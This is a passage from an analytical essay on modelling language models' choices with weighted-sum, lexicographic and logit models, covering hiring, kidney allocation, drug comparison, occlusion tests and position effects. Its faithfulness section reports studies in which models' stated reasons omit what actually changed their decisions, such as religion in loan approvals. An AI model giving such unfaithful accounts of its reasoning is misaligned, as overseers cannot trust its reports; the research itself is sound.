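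Randomness can't explain much of the unexplained 10 per cent of the variance, because the scores changed between runs for only 2.48 per cent of the combinations. Most of it must come from rounding and interactions. The typical error is 1.3 × √0.1, or about 0.4 points, which is more than the penalty for slightly different skills. The formula therefore describes broad differences well but could easily put two similar candidates in the wrong order.

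Even the additive part is more complicated than in the drug task. Gemini penalised daily rates both above and below the client's budget, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. A model with one weight for price could not capture this, because a single weight makes cheaper either always better or always worse. Gemini's justifications suggest that it treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found interactions between candidates' names and other attributes. For candidates with Arabic-sounding names, Gemini reduced the penalty for lack of experience by 0.071 points and increased the penalty for having no reputation by 0.068. They describe this as fundamentally different evaluation criteria, which seems too strong, since the adjustments they report for this group are about 3 to 13 per cent of the corresponding penalties. Small but systematic adjustments can still matter in hiring,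 and a weighted sum without interaction terms would miss them.

In a smaller test, Gemini ranked groups of three candidates instead of scoring them one at a time. Skills had by far the most influence, while experience and reputation counted for much less. The shares of names and education rose, but each share is a coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients, so when experience loses influence, the other shares rise even if their own coefficients stay the same. It is also unclear what Gemini had to do, because the printed ranking prompt is a copy of the scoring prompt. If the change is real, weights fitted to scores would poorly predict choices between candidates.

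### Strict priorities in kidney allocation

The strongest case for a lexicographic rule comes from choices between patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier studies.

In one experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependants. The language models answered the same 14 questions 60 times at a temperature of 1. The less common answer to a question made up 0.24 per cent of answers for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most variable model, compared with 17.31 per cent for people. The models' figures are unsurprisingly lower, because they come from repeated runs of one system, whereas the human figure reflects disagreement between individuals.

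Such consistent answers make weights hard to estimate, as they did when Gemini always chose the cheaper hotel room for the student.

Another experiment used eight patient profiles, which combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). Across all 28 pairs, DeepSeek V3 and R1 preferred the younger patient whenever the ages differed, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always preferred the lighter drinker. People usually put age before drinking, but could favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' strict priorities to a lexicographic ordering.

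This experiment can't distinguish a strict priority on age from a large weight on it. The patients' ages always differ by 40 years or not at all, so DeepSeek's answers show only that 40 years count for more than heavy drinking and cancer combined. A lexicographic chooser would also prefer a patient who was only one year younger, but no pair tests this.

The 14 questions provide some evidence against strict priorities. One offers a choice between a 90-year-old who doesn't drink and a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the 32-year-old, so a large enough age gap can outweigh its preference for lighter drinkers. DeepSeek R1, which otherwise put age first, chose a 32-year-old with two dependants over an 18-year-old with none in 35 per cent of runs. Both results fit a weighted sum with very unequal weights better than a lexicographic rule.

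In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), language models chose among three products. Being the highest rated raised a product's chance of being chosen by 98.0 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 90.9 for GPT-5. These effects are close to what choosing by rating alone would produce, but being the cheapest also raised the chance by 42.4 and 54.2 points, respectively. We can't tell from these averages whether the models weighed both rating and price or considered price only when ratings were tied.

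The priorities in the kidney study also depended on whether the models could see their earlier answers. Dickerson and colleagues kept earlier questions and answers in the prompt because people in the original studies would have remembered them. When they removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro no longer clearly prioritized either. When a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker were equally healthy, these two models chose whoever appeared as Patient A. Some of the strictness may therefore come from the models following the pattern of their own earlier answers.

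In the 14 questions, removing the history, shuffling the questions or swapping the patients changed preferences almost only where the patients had different numbers of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 36 per cent of questions when the patients swapped places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The temperature results look like a data error. On two questions, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose one patient at a temperature of 1 and always the other at 0 and 2. Changing the temperature should not reverse a unanimous choice twice, so the patients' labels were probably switched in some of the runs.

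Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the questions. The language models rarely did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others. Offering alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The models' lack of indecision fits a lexicographic rule, under which two different patients almost never tie. It also fits a weighted sum in a model that has learned to give definite answers, so it doesn't show which rule the models follow.

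### Cycles, irrelevant alternatives and decoys

Comparing answers across several sets of options can rule out a logit model, whatever its weights. One such test is for transitivity, which means that a chooser that prefers drug A to drug B and drug B to drug C should also prefer A to C. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) treats transitivity as one of two conditions for rational preferences, along with completeness, which requires the chooser to be able to compare any two options.

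Any rule that gives each drug a score of its own is transitive, but most attributes won is not. Suppose three drugs have the same durability and the following levels:

| Drug | Efficacy | Adherence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | medium | low |
| B | medium | low | high |
| C | low | high | medium |

Drug A beats B on efficacy and adherence, B beats C on efficacy and safety, and C beats A on adherence and safety. A language model that chose whichever drug was better on more attributes would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Freedman and Toni's 500 pairs involve only 81 profiles, so they should include a few hundred triples in which every drug is compared with the other two. Researchers could look for cycles in these triples without running new prompts.

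The logit model makes a stricter prediction, that log-odds add across pairs. If the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, they must be 0.9 for A over C, which gives probabilities of 60, 62 and 71 per cent. A language model could rank the drugs consistently and still violate this prediction.

Position effects can create false cycles. A model that always picks the first option will appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the options in each pair are listed in that order. Karnysheva and colleagues therefore ask about each pair in both orders and treat contradictory answers as indifference. They also propose ways to turn the answers into a consistent ranking, which is useful for building a product. Doing so removes any remaining cycles, so a researcher testing whether the model itself is consistent has to count them first.

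In Buchanan and Foster's experiment with financial assets, the models' choices almost perfectly satisfied transitivity and monotonicity, the requirement that a higher return or a lower risk makes an asset more attractive. The models did worst at treating identical options equally and at satisfying the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule from the bicycle and pony example that a third option shouldn't change the odds between the other two.

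In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured violations of IIA in a preregistered experiment with almost 300,000 calls. Their main subject, Jev, is a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each option without generating text. Jev sorted bank customers' messages and other short texts into categories. For each text, the researchers added a third option to the correct category and the strongest wrong one, then measured the change in the log-odds between the original two.

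Every kind of added option shifted the log-odds by more than random variation could explain. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52, and a shift of 0.52 would turn an even split into 63 to 37. When the added option paraphrased the wrong answer, the correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 per cent, whereas IIA predicts a fall to 49 per cent. The paraphrase took its share almost entirely from the wrong answer, just as the second bicycle should take its share from the first, so breaking the logit formula is more sensible here than following it.

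Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two local models. One scores each option separately, and its odds hardly moved. The other, the small language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base, reads all the options in one prompt, and its odds typically shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. Experiments on chat models also put the options in one prompt, so the same kind of shift could occur there. But Qwen3.5-4B-Base hasn't been trained to follow instructions and was right only 55 per cent of the time when choosing between two difficult categories. Its instability may be weak evidence about stronger models, or about choices without a correct answer.

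A violation of IIA also doesn't rule out a weighted sum of attributes. The formula fails for near-copies because it assumes that each option's noise is independent. If two nearly identical drugs share most of their noise, their scores can still be weighted sums even though the two drugs split roughly the share of choices that one would get alone.

The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, is harder to explain in this way. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), which credits the effect to Huber and colleagues (1982), describes how adding a decoy that is worse in every respect than one of two options, but not the other, can reverse the choice between them. In a random utility model whose scores don't depend on the menu, a new option can take choices away from the existing ones but never increase their share. If drug A becomes more popular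 because an inferior version of it is added to the list, the drugs' scores must depend on what else is available.

Rules based on ranks can produce this effect. Suppose drug A is more effective than drug B, but B is safer. A chooser gives each drug one point for every competitor it beats on efficacy and 1.2 points for every competitor it beats on safety, so B wins by 1.2 to 1. Adding drug C, which is worse than A on both attributes but more effective than B, changes the choice to A. A now beats two competitors on efficacy and one on safety, for 3.2 points, while B beats two on safety, for 2.4.

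Buchanan and Foster came close to testing for a decoy effect when they added an inferior third asset, but the resulting change in preference counts as a decoy effect only if the asset that beats the added one on every attribute gains. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite when they added a category similar to the wrong answer, and the wrong answer lost probability to the new category. A similar category isn't necessarily an inferior one, though, so this doesn't rule out a decoy effect in choices between drugs. Adding an inferior version of drug A to half of the drug prompts, and an inferior version of drug B to the other half, would test for it directly.

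## What happens when an attribute is hidden or equalised?

Occlusion tests whether a language model changes its choice between two drugs when one attribute is taken out of the comparison. Unlike a decoy, it changes the drugs' descriptions rather than adding an option. Freedman and Toni either drop the attribute by removing its levels from the prompt, which leaves three attributes to compare, or equalise it by setting it to medium for both drugs.

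Equalising an attribute reduces the difference between the drugs on that attribute to zero, which removes its contribution to the fitted choice model. The model therefore makes an exact prediction about the effect of equalising. In the invented example used to explain the fit, drug A was one level better on efficacy and adherence, two levels worse on safety and equal on durability.

| Attribute equalised | Contribution removed | New log-odds of A | Probability of A |
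|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.5 | 62% |
| Efficacy | +1.2 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Adherence | +0.4 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Durability | 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Safety | −1.2 | +1.7 | 85% |

The probability of choosing A falls below 50 per cent only when efficacy is equalised, so the choice model predicts a flip (a change of choice) only in that case. Safety matters just as much as efficacy here, but it favours B, so equalising it makes A more likely. Equalising adherence lowers the probability of choosing A by ten percentage points, which a researcher who looks only for flips would miss.

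### Why dropping and equalising can differ

The choice model can predict the effect of dropping an attribute only if we assume that the language model treats the two drugs as equal on it. The language model might instead guess the missing values. Drug A has low safety, and a doctor would be unlikely to consider such a drug unless it worked well, so the language model might assume that A is one level more effective than the other drug. Dropping efficacy would then leave the log-odds at 0.5, whereas equalising it would flip the choice.

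People do fill in missing attributes. *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (Islam, Louviere and Burke, 2007) reviews earlier work in which shoppers inferred a missing price from quality, or missing quality from price. According to *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice*, when some options are missing a value, buyers tend to interpret the gap in favour of the option that is better on an attribute they can compare.

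In their own experiment, Islam and colleagues asked students whether they would buy various pizzas and fruit juices, and showed 32 groups different subsets of seven optional attributes. Students were less likely to buy when the percentage of real juice was left out, perhaps because they assumed it was low, while leaving out information about added sugar made them more likely to buy. They also chose more consistently when attributes were missing, which increases all the remaining weights relative to the noise. But the students judged one product at a time, so any guess about a missing attribute affected the decision directly. In a choice between two drugs, a guess about efficacy matters only if the guess differs between the drugs.

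Language models may be less inclined to guess, since they often fail to notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they were poor at detecting omitted text and did much better when a placeholder marked the gap. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, gave language models the laboratory results of 500 coronary care patients and asked for the risk of death in hospital. A missing test is informative here, because doctors order some tests only when they suspect something serious. The models didn't use this information without an explicit instruction, even when the prompt said "Not measured". However, Kobayashi and colleagues measured whether the gaps improved the predictions, and a model could also respond to a gap without predicting any better.

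In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), hiding information had a very different effect from changing it. The researchers described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this could not be determined. When the men's wealth was left out of the description, both GPT models often picked the man who was asking for help. When the men's wealth was swapped, GPT-3.5 still mostly declined to choose, but it picked the man asking for help more than twice as often as with the original description. Mentioning wealth seems to have made the GPT models less likely to pick either man, whichever one was rich. Equalising wealth would have kept that mention in the prompt, so it might have missed this effect.

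When Freedman and Toni equalised an attribute, they used only the level "medium" for both drugs, which still gives the language model information. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that any fixed value used to represent a missing feature can affect the prediction, and that two sensible choices, such as zero and the average, may give different results. If the language model follows a weighted sum, the shared level makes no difference, but it could matter if attributes interact, as efficacy and adherence might. Setting both drugs to low, then medium, then high would therefore test whether the model follows a weighted sum, as well as how important the attribute is.

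### The effect on choices

The main occlusion test used GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning on the drug theme. Each of 400 test prompts had eight altered versions, which dropped or equalised one attribute at a time. Efficacy ranked first by fitted weight, followed by safety, durability and adherence. The higher an attribute ranked, the more often occluding it changed the choice.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-14B on policy, with thinking off, and with the instruct version of Ministral-3-14B on software. Equalising the attribute with the largest weight changed 46.0 per cent of Qwen's choices and 38.0 per cent of Ministral's. The table compares each attribute's share of the total weight with its share of the total effect of each occlusion.

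| Model and attribute | Share of weight | Share of drop effect | Share of equalise effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: effectiveness | 39.9% | 43.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen: compliance | 22.3% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen: safety | 21.6% | 20.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen: ease of implementation | 16.2% | 17.6% | 16.1% |
| Ministral: reliability | 38.4% | 38.9% | 37.3% |
| Ministral: capability | 28.2% | 30.9% | 30.4% |
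| Ministral: maintainability | 19.5% | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| Ministral: ease of adoption | 13.9% | 11.9% | 13.4% |

Freedman and Toni summarise the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which for four attributes is

ρ = 1 − Σ D² / 10

where D is the difference between an attribute's two ranks. For Ministral, the order of the weights matches the order of the effects exactly, so ρ is 1.00. For Qwen, compliance and safety change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.80. Both kinds of occlusion give the same two correlations.

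These correlations are limited evidence, because four attributes have only 24 possible orders. One matches the weights exactly and three others differ by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order reaches 0.80 or more one time in six. If the three models' orders were random and independent, all three would reach that level one time in 216. Qwen's order only swaps compliance and safety, which have almost the same weight, so its 0.80 is hardly a failure. The shares are more informative than the correlations, and each effect share is within five percentage points of its weight share. The two don't have to match exactly even if the weighted sum is correct, because whether a choice flips also depends on how close it was originally.

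Freedman and Toni also equalised each of the six attributes in the hospital task. The share of choices that changed ranged from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 10.8 to 22.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5-mini's choices were most sensitive to threat reduction, and Qwen3-14B's to service continuity.

Some of these changes would have happened without any occlusion. In the worked example, two independent answers to the original prompt would differ 47 per cent of the time. If efficacy were equalised in the prompt for one of them, they would differ 54 per cent of the time. Equalising efficacy nearly halves the probability of A but raises the flip rate by only seven percentage points.

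In the hospital task, two answers to the same problem differed 17.8 per cent of the time for GPT-5-mini and 13.9 per cent for Qwen. These rates are higher than the lowest flip rates after occlusion, so the least important attributes may have had little or no effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the disagreement rates also reflect changes in label and attribute order. Running every unaltered prompt a second time would show how many flips to subtract.

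Equalising an attribute changed the stated driver more often than it changed the choice. The stated driver changed in up to 43.0 per cent of cases for GPT-5-mini and 42.0 per cent for Qwen. Freedman and Toni infer that reasons are less stable than choices. However, some of this instability comes from the test itself, because threat reduction, for example, can't sensibly be the reason for choosing between two plans that are equal on it. If a language model changed its stated driver only when the researcher equalised that attribute, equalising six attributes in turn would still change the stated driver in a sixth of cases on average. A better measure would count only the cases in which the equalised attribute was not the one the model originally named.

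### When the stated and fitted drivers disagree

Freedman and Toni tested 314 cases, from the three settings with four attributes, in which the language model named a different attribute from the fitted driver. They hid the named attribute and the fitted driver separately and counted how often the choice changed.

| Occluded attribute | Choice changed after drop | Choice changed after equalise |
|---|---|---|
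| Fitted driver | 186 (59.2%) | 187 (59.6%) |
| Stated driver | 113 (36.0%) | 96 (30.6%) |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the drop test, it is at least four standard errors if the cases are independent, though the real uncertainty is larger because several cases can come from the same problem. Dropping the attribute and equalising it give almost the same result for the fitted driver, so guesses about missing levels probably didn't matter much overall.

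But the comparison favours the fitted driver, which this test defines as the attribute that contributes most towards the option the language model chose. The stated driver may not favour that option at all. If the language model chooses drug A and names safety as its reason, although B is safer, equalising safety should make it even more likely to choose A. Safety is a poor explanation in such cases, but including them lowers the flip rate for stated drivers without showing which of two plausible reasons was the real one. It would be fairer to restrict the test to cases in which both attributes favour the chosen drug.

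A similar problem arises when the chosen drug is better on only one attribute, which must then be the fitted driver. Equalising that attribute leaves the chosen drug with no advantage, so a flip is weak evidence for the particular weights.

Equalising the stated driver could still have changed more choices than equalising the fitted one, because the weights are averages over many problems. A language model might usually follow efficacy but rely on safety in the cases where it names safety. In fact, equalising the fitted driver changed more choices, so the language models' answers did not, on the whole, correct the choice model where the two disagreed. They may have done so in some of the 314 cases, but the totals can't show this.

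### What occlusion can establish

Occlusion can add a lot to a fitted model when researchers study decisions they didn't design. For example, if safer drugs were usually also more effective, the safety weight in a regression might reflect the influence of efficacy, and changing safety alone would reveal the mistake. The drug experiment already varies the attributes almost independently, so its weights estimate the effects of changing them even without occlusion.

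Equalised pairs also resemble the data used to fit the weights. If all pairs with a trade-off are equally likely, the two drugs already match on any given attribute in 24 per cent of them. After a researcher equalises an attribute, 72 per cent of the pairs still involve a trade-off among the other three. In the remaining 28 per cent, one drug has lost its only advantage. The fitting data contain no such pairs, but the choice in them is easy. A weighted sum that predicts held-out choices well should therefore predict most of these flips too. If it failed, we would have reason to doubt the weights, but its success adds only a little to the earlier evidence.

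Dropping an attribute is a more novel test, because the fitting data contain no prompts with three attributes. But if the choice model predicted wrongly, we wouldn't know whether its weights were wrong or the language model had guessed the missing attribute's level.

Neither form of occlusion shows how the language model combines the attributes. Suppose the language model in the worked example follows the efficacy-first rule. It chooses A at first, switches to the safer drug, B, when efficacy is equalised, and still chooses A when any other attribute is equalised. The weighted sum predicts the same most likely choice in all five rows of the table. Occlusion therefore confirms that efficacy matters but leaves both rules possible, and each rule could correspond to many different computations inside the network. Intervening on internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing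 a prompt, is a more direct way to study those computations.

Equalising two attributes at once is one way to learn more from occlusion. Under the weighted sum, equalising both efficacy and safety removes contributions of +1.2 and −1.2, so the probability of A should return to 62 per cent. A different result would suggest an interaction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises research on explanations because most tests change one concept at a time and so can miss how concepts combine.

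### Similar tests of explanations

That research is about whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what influenced the answer. The usual test also changes the input, but it compares the effect with the explanation instead of with fitted weights. In the simplest form, described in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), the researcher inserts a word into the problem and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word.

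Two of the newer tests handle random flips better than Freedman and Toni's. Matton and colleagues collect 50 answers to each version of a question and compare the whole distributions, so they can detect a shift from 62 to 52 per cent that leaves the most common answer unchanged. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) collect one answer per version but count the changes in each direction. Random variation should produce about as many changes from rejection to approval as from approval to rejection, so they look for a significant imbalance.

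Using this method on 2,500 loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. A researcher could improve the drug test with the same count, by equalising efficacy and then subtracting the switches towards the originally more effective drug from the switches away from it. Most of the random flips would cancel out.

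Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar case. They showed a second language model the first case and the first model's answer, with and without the explanation, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to the similar case. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

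One could judge the fitted and stated drivers by how well each predicts the answers to altered drug prompts. The 314 cases are a narrow version of that test, since they include only cases where the two differ and limit the language model's stated reason to a single word or phrase. An observer would have much more to predict from with a full explanation, such as that A's efficacy outweighed its poor safety.

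## How far do order, wording and repeated sampling change the result?

A language model can give different answers about the same two drugs because the prompt swaps their positions or labels, lists their attributes in a different order, or describes them in different words, or because the software samples different tokens. Published consistency figures often combine the effects of several of these causes.

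One example is the 73.3 per cent agreement that Freedman and Toni found between answers to the same problem. The twelve answers come from two attribute orders, two ways of assigning the labels and three samples, so their 66 pairs differ in the following ways:

| What differs between the two answers | Pairs per problem |
|---|---|
| Only the sample | 12 |
| Sample and position of the drugs | 18 |
| Sample and order of the attributes | 18 |
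| All of these | 18 |

Agreement in the first row would show the effect of sampling alone, and any further drop in the second row would show the effect of position. Freedman and Toni report only the overall figure, but their data are enough to calculate all four rates. The lowest possible agreement is about 45 per cent, because 30 of the 66 pairs agree even when six answers favour each drug. Their 73.3 per cent is about halfway between that minimum and perfect agreement.

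### Averaging or adding a term

Researchers can average out sampling noise by repeating the prompt, and the logit model already allows for this noise. They can also average over the two orders of the options, but this distorts the estimated weights. Suppose the attributes give drug A a lead of 1 in log-odds, and coming first adds 2 while coming second subtracts 2. The language model then picks A with a probability of 95 per cent when A comes first (1 + 2 = 3) and 27 per cent when it comes second (1 − 2 = −1). The average is 61 per cent, or log-odds of 0.45. If the lead is 2, the probabilities are 98 and 50 per cent, and their average corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Averaging shrinks both leads and makes the larger one 2.3 times the smaller instead of twice.

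Adding a position term to the model avoids this problem. The fit then estimates the position effect from the difference between the two orders and recovers the true leads. In Freedman and Toni's model of choices between two drugs, the intercept is the position term. A single term assumes that position adds the same amount for every pair, which one can check by estimating the effect separately for close and lopsided pairs.

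The same approach works for other habits unrelated to the merits of the options. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a coin was in a red or a blue box, and showed them how many boxes of each colour there were. Their choice model had one term for a general preference for red and another for how consistently the language model chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured red and DeepSeek R1 favoured blue, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had little or no bias. Without the colour term, these preferences could have looked like inconsistency.

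Neither averaging over both orders nor adding a position term helps when a model chooses by position alone, as the small models that Reusens and colleagues dropped from their hotel study often did. A researcher can then only report the failure. If a model always chooses the first room, averaging gives every room 50 per cent, as if the model were indifferent. A position term would explain every choice and leave nothing from which to estimate the other weights.

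The order of the attributes needs a different kind of term, because it may change the attributes' weights instead of adding a constant to one option. If a language model gives extra weight to the first attribute, safety might have a weight of b + c when it is listed first and b when it is listed later. One could estimate c from Freedman and Toni's data, because each attribute comes first in one of their four orders.

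### Eight products on a page

The most detailed measurements of position effects come from Allouah and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose from pages showing two rows of four products. Allouah and colleagues asked the models for a good product for a typical person and told them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The experiment covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 random pages for each, so every model made nearly 4,000 choices.

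Because the positions were random, the fit could separate the effect of position from the products' appeal. Being in the top row added 1.22 to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, this multiplies the odds of choosing the product by exp(1.22), or about 3.4.

The models differed more in which columns they favoured. The table combines the row and column coefficients to show how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. Without position effects, every entry would be 12.5 per cent.

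| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
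| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

The top left corner is by far the best place for a seller whose customers use GPT-4.1, but it is slightly worse than average for one whose customers use Claude. Researchers therefore can't apply a correction estimated for one model to another.

The position effect can also be expressed as a price increase. Because the choice model uses the logarithm of price, the result is a percentage instead of an amount in dollars. For Claude, the weight of log price is −1.623, so multiplying the price by λ offsets the advantage of the top row when

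1.623 × ln λ = 1.224

λ = exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets a price increase of slightly more than 100 per cent for Claude, 91 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 17 per cent for Gemini. An extra 0.1 stars offsets an increase of 35 per cent for Claude, 67 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 28 per cent for Gemini. An "Overall Pick" tag offsets an increase of between 65 and 138 per cent, while a "Sponsored" tag makes a product less attractive by as much as a price increase of roughly 9 to 17 per cent would.

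Product order affects the models' choices even when they don't have to read a screenshot. When Allouah and colleagues supplied the product data as a text list, the odds of Claude choosing a product were 7.5 times as high in first place as in last. For GPT-4.1, they were 2.9 times as high. Gemini favoured the third place.

### When one product is plainly better

Allouah and colleagues tested models on products that were identical except for price or rating. When one product was 1 per cent cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed 63.7 per cent of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. In their explanations,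 the models sometimes treated all the products as identical, called the difference insignificant, or dismissed a lower price as a display error.

The fitted weights predict far more of these mistakes than actually occurred. For GPT-4.1, a 1 per cent discount adds only about 0.016 to a product's score. The choice model therefore predicts that GPT-4.1 would choose the cheaper product about 13 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance. GPT-4.1 actually chose it about 91 per cent of the time.

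Either the models choose with much less noise when one option is plainly better, or price counts for more when nothing else differs. Both explanations support Freedman and Toni's decision to leave such pairs out. They also limit which choices the position coefficients apply to. A place in the top row may be worth twice the price when products differ in many ways, but a 1 per cent discount can outweigh it when they are otherwise the same.

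### Telling the model to ignore position

In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new prompts. One told the model not to be influenced by a product's position. The other added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the coefficient for the top row, with the equivalent price increase in brackets.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
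|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.25 (105%) | 1.08 (97%) | 0.66 (40%) |
| Ignore position | 1.04 (80%) | 0.98 (75%) | 0.42 (23%) |
| Ignore position, price-sensitive user | 0.60 (11%) | 0.62 (7%) | −0.21 (−3%) |

Telling the models to ignore position had only a weak effect. Allouah and colleagues call the change for Claude statistically insignificant, but based on their published standard errors of about 0.045, the drop of 0.21 is more than three times its own standard error. The instruction seems to have helped Claude a little, although being in the top row still multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 2.8.

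Mentioning that the user was price-sensitive reduced the position effect much more, at least when the effect is measured in terms of price, partly because the weight of price became three to six times as large. Position may matter most when the prompt gives the model little other basis for choosing, which would also explain why the models mostly chose a plainly better product whatever its position. If so, position effects may be larger with the drug task's vague objective than with a precise goal.

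Model updates can also change position effects. Allouah and colleagues found a top-row coefficient of −0.07 for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.59 for the official release that replaced it. The preview's preference for the bottom row was tiny, so the main change was that a clear row effect appeared, though they describe it as an inversion of the bias. Product choices also shifted, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

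The official version wasn't stable either. With the same prompt and design, its top-row coefficient rose from 0.34 in early August to 0.66 in late September, while the coefficients for Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed. Researchers should therefore randomise positions in every new experiment instead of subtracting an effect estimated earlier.

### Order effects in newer models

Position effects seem smaller in 2026 models, but most of the evidence comes from questions with right answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to each multiple-choice exam question in each of the four positions in turn, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best position and the worst. When the models answered directly, the gap was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B.

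Asking the models to think step by step reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the effect in DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected, though the pattern is uneven. The direct-answer gap was 12.1 points for the largest Qwen3 model and 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The gap also varied by language, and GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

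Option order can have a small effect on exam accuracy but a large effect on subjective choices. Suppose coming first adds 1 to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts 1. A model with log-odds of 5 for the correct answer before this effect will choose it 99.8 per cent of the time when it comes first and 98.2 per cent when it comes second. For two equally good drugs, A and B, the same effect changes the probability of choosing A from 73 per cent when it comes first to 27 per cent when it comes second.

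*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested mainly open-weight models on questions with 5 to 160 options and found that their preference for early options grew with the length of the list. Reversing the numbering did not remove this preference, so it depended on an option's position and not just its number. Combining answers from several shuffled versions of the list raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points at 160 options. Step-by-step reasoning also improved accuracy, but did little to reduce the preference for early options.

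Order doesn't always have a strong effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models' choices were spread almost evenly across positions when the order was random. None of these studies repeats the shopping experiment with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the top row still affects choices as much.

### Wording

Two hotel rooms can be shown in only two orders, but each can be described in countless ways. Researchers can average over a sample of paraphrases, or vary one feature of the wording, such as length, and give that feature its own term in the choice model. If they use a single wording, they can only report it and limit their conclusions to it.

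Reusens and colleagues tested one change of wording with Llama 3.3 70B. Their original prompt said the hotel club offered extras such as breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When they shortened this to say only that the user had access to the club, Llama's willingness to pay for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Swapping the two rooms had reduced it only to HK$1,529.

Reusens and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions make an attribute seem more important, and warn that sellers could exploit this. But the shorter description also leaves out the breakfast and cocktails, which are worth money, so a sensible assistant should value the club more when it knows about them. To test the effect of length alone, one could describe the same services in more words, or add empty phrases to the smartphone's description. Even the lower value for the club is about twice what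 the hotel guests in the earlier human study would pay.

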